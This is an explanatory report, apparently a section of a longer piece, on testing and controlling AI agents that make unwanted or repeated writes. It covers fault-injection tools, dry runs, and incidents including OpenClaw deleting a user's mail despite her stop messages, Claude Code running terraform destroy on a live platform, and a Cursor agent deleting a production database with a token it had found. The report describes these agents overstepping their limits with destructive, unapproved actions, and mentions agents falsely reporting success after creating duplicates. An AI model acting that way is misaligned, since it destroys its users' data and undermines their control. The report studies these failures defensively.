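Two tools released this year make fault injection easier, though neither tests for duplicates. AgentChaos, by Tan, Sun and colleagues, intercepts the traffic between an agent and its model. Its 65 settings include server errors, timeouts, empty replies and replies cut to 30% of their length, and the faults can occur once, on every call, at random or in a burst. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, MapCoder, a coding system that passes work through a fixed series of stages, lost 49 percentage points on a programming test.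 In the figures on the project's website, MapCoder is the least robust system with all four models tested, but the order of the other three systems changes, which contradicts the site's claim that the whole order is identical across models.

AgentChaos's faults affect the model's replies, so it can't simulate a payment company that makes a charge but loses the confirmation. It could expose a harness that repeats a whole step, including a finished write, when the model's reply is lost, but only if somebody counts the writes.

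*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) tests agents by changing the answers their tools return. It records a normal run, then repeats it with the same stored answers except for one, which it replaces with a timeout, an error, out-of-date data or one of nine other faults. The developer can then add a fix and repeat the same fault to see whether the fix helps. Of 120 scenarios, the best of five agent configurations passed 105 and the worst passed 77.

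One of these results would be dangerous to apply to writes. When a tool timed out, the weakest agent passed 3 of 10 scenarios, and an automatic retry raised this to 10 of 10. The retry sends the call again, which works well for a lookup but takes the money twice if a charge has already gone through. Li notes that neither AgentCheck nor AgentChaos tracks whether a failed write took effect, so a firm could find that retries work in testing and then create duplicates in live use.

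AgentCheck also makes real tool calls, both in the first, normal run and in later runs once the agent departs from the recording. Mazumder and Lia therefore intend it for servers that only read data or are isolated from real systems.

A planned fault may also fail to occur. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), two types of fault depended on the agent calling a particular tool, and they took effect in only 71% and 74% of trials. If a firm counted the other trials as successes, its agent would look more reliable than it is. Xu's first set of trials had a related problem, because it lacked direct records of whether a reply had been dropped or merely delayed. Xu added those records and ran new trials.

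Crashes need testing at several points, because the damage depends on when they happen. Jarmak describes five points at which to kill a run, from before the work starts to after the result is safely stored. For a billing agent, the most revealing point is between the charge and the harness's record of it.

When a test produces a duplicate, the order of events shows what to fix. In 44 runs studied by He and colleagues, an agent relied on a false answer that later evidence contradicted. That evidence arrived before the agent first used the answer in 17 runs and afterwards in 27. Better instructions or a better model may help if the billing agent repeats a charge that was already in the list it had just read, but if the list was still empty, the firm needs an idempotency key.

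### Tools that write during a dry run

As with GitHub's custom jobs, a dry-run flag works only if the tool acts on it. A service that ignores fields it doesn't recognise would treat a charge marked "dry run" as an ordinary charge. Trofimov and Novikov examined how 98,291 MCP tools use the standard tool labels and concluded that the labels can't fully express the ability to preview an effect, or any of the other guarantees needed to rule out the paper's eight kinds of fault.

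A firm can test a tool's dry-run flag by sending a marked charge to a test account with the flag on, then checking whether the charge appears. It should repeat the test after each update and for each type of write, because a tool may support the flag for charges but not for refunds. Until a tool passes, the harness should intercept its writes rather than rely on the flag. The firm should also check that the test system is isolated, since several test environments in 2026 turned out to be connected to live systems.

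A dry run can also affect the real system even when its flag works. If it makes its changes in a database transaction and then rolls them back, some counters keep their new values, so a rehearsed invoice may use up an invoice number. The transaction can also lock records while it stays open. If it stays open while a bookkeeper reviews the changes, other programs may be unable to update those records. The dry run should save its list of changes and close the transaction before anyone reviews the list.

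The opposite problem is a live write that does more than the preview listed. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an approved change that marks an invoice as paid, after which a database trigger, a rule that runs automatically after a change, adds a notification that nobody approved. The paper's system, EffectMatch, makes the change inside a transaction, compares everything that changed with the approved result, and rolls it all back if they differ. On twelve business tasks, it let every normal run through and stopped the mismatch in all 39 combinations of task and fault. This works for changes that the database can roll back, but once an email or a payment has left the system, EffectMatch can only stop the steps that follow.

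### Plans that nobody reads

Documented cases in which a reviewer approved a long preview unread and harm followed are hard to find, perhaps because the records look the same whether or not the reviewer read the plan. But if one line of a 200-line preview is wrong, a reviewer who reads 20 lines at random has only a 10% chance of seeing the error. Reading all 200 lines at five seconds each takes almost 17 minutes, so an approval after 30 seconds is good evidence that the reviewer didn't read them all.

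A firm can have a program do the comparison and show the reviewer only the exceptions. It can also measure how carefully reviewers check previews by planting errors. The harness occasionally adds a charge for a fictitious customer to a preview and removes it before the live run. If reviewers catch four of ten planted charges, the firm should not count on them to catch a real error. The fictitious customer should have no working card, in case the harness fails to remove the charge.

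Reading a plan carefully is useless if rejecting it doesn't stop the run. Jarmak warns that a review can record a rejection without blocking the action, and recommends testing an approval step by trying to make it fail. The bookkeeper can reject a harmless plan, such as one that opens a single test ticket, and check whether the ticket appears.

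## What do incidents of repeated action reveal about control?

Firms seldom publish how their limits or approval steps failed. The fullest account of software repeating writes by mistake predates AI agents and exists because a regulator investigated. On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million when its software kept filling customer orders it had already filled.

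### 212 orders and four million trades

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), sets out the facts. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings. Like the AWS outage of 2025, the incident did not involve a language model.

Knight's router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent those to the stock exchanges. An old function called Power Peg had a counter that stopped it once the customer's order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting the function. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of the eight servers but missed the eighth. The new software reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg. When orders with that flag reached the eighth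 server, Power Peg started without its counter.

The router sent millions of orders to the market in about 45 minutes in response to 212 customer orders, resulting in 4 million trades. That is about 19,000 trades per customer order and almost 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold another $3.15 billion it hadn't meant to sell.

Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were filled, but that information never reached the router. The SEC found that Knight had no control to compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it. A harness makes the same comparison when it checks planned charges against invoices, but Knight needed the comparison to run on live writes.

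Knight did have warnings and limits, but none of them could block an order:

- From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". The market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.
- The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit. If the $6.65 billion in positions built up evenly in that account, they passed the limit in less than a second.
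- A monitoring screen showed the growing positions but not the limits, so whoever watched it had to know them. Senior staff noticed the positions when the market opened but couldn't quickly tell where they came from.

Knight also had no procedure for shutting down the router, so staff looked for the fault while the router kept making an average of about 89,000 trades a minute. In one attempted fix, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked properly, which caused Power Peg to start on those servers too. Disconnecting the router first would have given them time to diagnose the fault safely.

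An earlier incident could have prompted Knight to review its controls more widely. In October 2011 Knight ran a weekend disaster test, and one trading desk was still using the test data to quote prices when the market opened on Monday. The mistake cost almost $7.5 million. Knight corrected the system involved but didn't ask whether its other controls could stop erroneous orders. After the 2012 losses it paid a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013).

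An agent that calls one tool per turn can't trade as fast as Knight Capital's system did, but an agent that writes and runs a program can repeat a write request as fast as the service accepts it.

### Stop messages that did not stop the agent

In February 2026, an open-source agent called OpenClaw deleted emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta. The agent ran on a Mac mini in her home and took instructions by chat. She had told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she said so. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts and describes her screenshots.

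Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that Yue's arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. By her account, her much larger real inbox triggered compaction, and the instruction to wait was lost. The test inbox had never triggered compaction, so those weeks of success were no evidence that the instruction would survive it.

The agent began running commands to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of emails to keep. One command carried the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". The loop was making progress, since each pass removed more mail, but Yue had approved none of it. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she sent "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent continued until she ran to the Mac mini and killed its processes,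 according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*.

A stop message is reliable only if the harness acts on it, because a message treated as ordinary chat goes to the model, which may ignore it. Readers told Yue that OpenClaw's harness did recognise a plain "stop", but none of her messages consisted of that word alone. The release notes for version 2026.2.24, numbered for the day after her post, list two of her three messages, "stop openclaw" and the exact phrase "do not do that", among newly recognised commands (OpenClaw, 2026). The notes don't mention Yue, so the connection to her post is an inference. They also keep the rule that a stop phrase must stand alone, so her third message, "Stop don't do anything", may still go unrecognised.

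Ending the model's run might not have been enough either. If the agent has already started a program that trashes mail, that program can keep running after the run ends, like the background programs in *Agents of Chaos*. Killing the processes on the computer ends both the run and the program. Revoking the agent's access at the mail service would also have worked, and Yue could probably have done that from her phone.

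It isn't certain that compaction was the cause. Gizmodo reports that the agent later said it remembered the order and had "violated" it. The agent's statement is weak evidence against Yue's explanation, because her question had apparently brought the order back into the history. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had also deleted every instruction to "be proactive" she could find in the agent's files, but told another user she might have missed something.

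Under either explanation, the only safeguard against the deletions was a sentence in a chat. The agent needed only read access to suggest what to delete. With only that access, it couldn't have deleted anything, even after losing the instruction. Afterwards the agent wrote her rule into its memory file, which compaction doesn't erase. The rule is now harder to lose, but it still works only if the model follows it.

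### Two floods with little on record

Chris Boyd, a software engineer, used OpenClaw in late January to send himself a news digest at 5:30 every morning. After he gave the agent access to iMessage, it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed random contacts, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026).

A longer version of the report, The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026), doesn't explain what caused the messages or how Boyd stopped them. The agent may have been answering its own messages, or its software may have been resending messages that had already gone through. Boyd called OpenClaw dangerous and rewrote parts of its code. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, replied that the software was unfinished and that the main security breaches came from users who hadn't read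 its guidelines. His reply doesn't explain why the agent sent 500 messages.

Whatever the cause, a limit of five messages a day to each person would have helped, because Boyd and his wife would have received at most ten a day between them. The limit would protect everyone else less, since an agent with access to 200 contacts could still send 1,000 messages a day. A list of permitted recipients would stop the agent from messaging anyone not on it.

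Pipefy, which sells software for automating office work, published a short write-up of a loop on its own platform. An automation triggered a series of events that kept triggering automations, causing delays and intermittent problems in the platform's AI features. Staff ended the loop by deactivating the automations involved. The company then planned rate limits, an emergency stop and alerts for when to use it.

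Pipefy's write-up gives no date and doesn't mention a language-model agent. It also omits how often the automations ran and whether they changed any customer's records more than once. It is useful mainly as an example of a company that ended a loop by cutting off its trigger.

### A clean-up that deleted the original

On 26 February, three days after Yue's post, Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to set up a new website with Terraform. He already used Terraform for the platform that runs his online courses. He had recently changed computers and left the state file, Terraform's list of what already exists, on the old one. Grigorev describes what followed in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*.

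Without the state file, Terraform planned to build everything again. Claude Code ran the plan and began to apply it. Grigorev noticed a long list of new items, knew that the infrastructure already existed, and cancelled the run, but by then Terraform had created some duplicates. The plan showed the mistake, but he had not read it before letting the agent apply it.

He then told the agent to delete only the duplicates, which it started to do with AWS's command-line tool. Meanwhile he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer so that the agent could compare the two. He didn't notice that the agent had unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform.

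When the agent had trouble with the deletions, it said it would use "terraform destroy" instead, a command that deletes what the state file lists. Grigorev thought the reasoning was sensible and didn't intervene. The command deleted the platform's servers, its network and a database holding two and a half years of students' work, along with the automatic snapshots.

The command might have been a reasonable clean-up with the newer state file, but it was disastrous with the old one. Counting the deletions might not have revealed the difference, because ten servers and their ten duplicates give the same count. The harness needed to compare the items themselves, since the clean-up was safe only if everything Terraform planned to delete had been created that evening. The live database was years old, so it would have failed this check.

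Grigorev discovered the loss when the course site went down. To get help faster, he moved to a support plan that added about 10% to his bill. AWS's support staff found a snapshot that he couldn't see in his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone held 1,943,200 rows.

He has since moved the state file to shared storage, switched on deletion protection and set up backups that Terraform doesn't manage. A program restores a backup every night to check that it works. He no longer lets agents run Terraform, and instead reviews each plan and types the commands himself, which is safer but gives up much of the convenience of an agent. Claude had advised him to keep the new website separate from the course platform, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

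### One call, with nothing to count

In April, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, lost its live database in a single request. Its founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a test environment when it had a credential problem. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a disk rented from the hosting company Railway. It authorized the deletion with an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The volume held the live data, and the deletion took nine seconds.

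Neither a loop limit nor a detector for repeated calls would have helped, because the first call did all the damage. Protection against repeats would also have made no difference, since deleting a volume is idempotent. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but a stop command would have had to arrive within nine seconds.

A delay before the deletion became final would have helped. Railway already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion made through its website, but deletions through its programming interface took effect immediately. After the incident, Railway extended the 48 hours to those deletions too, as its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) explains. A delay works well for a missing database, which people notice within minutes, but it would work less well for a duplicate charge that a customer finds on a statement three weeks later.

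PocketOS first restored a backup that was three months old. Its customers spent Saturday handing over cars without records of who had booked them. Newer customers no longer had accounts in the restored database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them. An agent that restarts from an old checkpoint has the same problem, because its saved state no longer matches the external systems.

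Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reports that Railway later recovered all of the customer's data.

### What stood between the agent and the write

The cases differ in what went wrong, but the weaknesses overlap:

| Case | What was meant to prevent the unwanted writes | How they ended | Was access wider than the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
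| Knight Capital | Limits that couldn't block orders | Knight stopped sending orders after about 45 minutes | No, the router had to trade |
| Yue | An instruction in the chat | She killed the processes | Yes, the task needed only reading |
| Boyd | Not reported | Not reported | Yes, it reached random contacts |
| Pipefy | Not reported | Staff deactivated the automations | Not reported |
| Grigorev | His own attention | The deletion ran to completion | Yes, it covered the live platform |
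| PocketOS | Written rules for the agent | The single call finished | Yes, the token covered the whole account |

Narrower access would have prevented the worst damage in three of these cases. Yue's agent did not need permission to delete, Grigorev's did not need access to the course platform, and PocketOS had created its token only to manage web addresses. Amazon described a similar weakness when it disputed a *Financial Times* report linking its coding assistant Kiro to a 13-hour disruption of an AWS cost tool in December 2025. Amazon blamed a "misconfigured role", meaning the wrong permissions, and argued that any tool or person could have caused the same problem, according to ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), a round-up by an accountants' institute.

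Narrower access does much less to prevent duplicates. A billing agent needs permission to charge customers, and that permission also lets it charge them twice. Knight's router was doing its normal job, but far too often. A control outside the agent has to compare the writes with the work ordered and block the next write when they no longer match. No account of the six cases describes such a control.

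### Owners' accounts and companies' replies

Most of these details come from people with a stake in the story. Crane had already contacted lawyers when he wrote his account, and Abdelwahab's reply also promotes Railway's products for agents. Both men quote the same deletion command and agree that the token allowed too much access, so those facts are fairly reliable.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about how far customers could restrict a token. Crane complains that every token is effectively all-powerful. Abdelwahab lists tokens for a whole account, a workspace or a single project, and concedes that the website made the broadest choice the easiest. Both have a point. A project token would have limited the damage to one project, and could have been restricted further to one environment. But as Abdelwahab describes them, the tokens differ in where they work and not in what they allow, so a customer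 could not get one that could manage web addresses but not delete a disk.

Crane also believed that the backups had been deleted with the volume. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion made them look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups elsewhere. The recovery supports Railway's account of the backups. But when Crane wrote, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway had not yet told him whether recovery was possible.

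Crane treats the agent's written "confession" as proof that it broke rules it had been given. The rule it quoted bans destructive git commands, which act on a project's version history, unless the user asks for them. Deleting a disk through Railway's interface isn't a git command, so the rule as quoted didn't cover it. The agent wrote the confession after Crane asked for an explanation, and what it wrote may not be why it made the deletion. Tom's Hardware found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about the case (*Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back*).

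Abdelwahab writes that Railway's built-in agent stages every destructive operation for the user to review. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, however, the customer johanstivenrengifo reports that the agent deleted the database and its disk and put an empty one in its place when asked to analyse a connection error. Nobody replied in the thread, so it is unclear whether the customer had approved a staged change without reading it. The agent may also have changed since then.

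Grigorev and Yue mostly blamed themselves. Yue called hers a "rookie mistake", and Grigorev wrote that he had relied too much on the agent and on untested backups. People have little reason to invent their own errors, so these admissions are credible. But an owner's mistake doesn't rule out a fault in the product, and a chat agent that ignores "STOP OPENCLAW" has a design problem regardless of who set it up.

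### Loud deletions and quiet duplicates

Details change as a story spreads. Goldman reports that the agent deleted Yue's entire inbox. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated summary, puts the number of deleted emails in the hundreds. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent tried to delete emails. None of them reports how many emails Yue recovered, but the commands in her screenshot moved mail to the trash, so she may have been able to restore it. Even the SEC's own accounts of Knight differ, with 4 million orders in its press release and 4 million trades in its formal findings.

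The databases also can't show how often such incidents happen. The OECD's monitor collects incidents from news reports, so it misses whatever the press doesn't cover. The AI Incident Database created its entry on Yue almost four months after the event, based on one article. It also groups similar incidents under the first one reported, so further cases of lost inboxes might not add new entries.

News coverage favours events that are sudden and easy to picture. ICAEW's round-up was written for accountants, but its examples include Yue's inbox, PocketOS and a wiped hard drive, and no duplicated payments or invoices. When a customer is charged $80 instead of $40 and asks for a refund, the firm has no reason to publicise the error. A firm may not even find out about a duplicate, since agents in Li's simulations usually reported success after creating one.

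Deletions can also receive little public attention. The support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) records that another Railway customer lost a database volume eleven days before the PocketOS incident. An employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. The thread doesn't establish whether an agent made the API call. Railway changed its deletion rule only after Crane's post had drawn wide attention.

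The record also leaves out cases where controls worked. If a harness blocks the fourth email and the agent stops, there is no incident to report. The reported cases therefore show only that particular controls were absent or how they failed, not that limits usually fail.

Published cases could mislead readers about how common each kind of failure is. Suppose agents cause 40 serious deletions and 1,000 duplicate charges in a year, and the news covers one deletion in ten and one duplicate charge in a thousand. Readers would learn of four deletions and one duplicate charge, so deletions would seem four times as common, when duplicate charges are 25 times as common. These figures are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real reporting rates.
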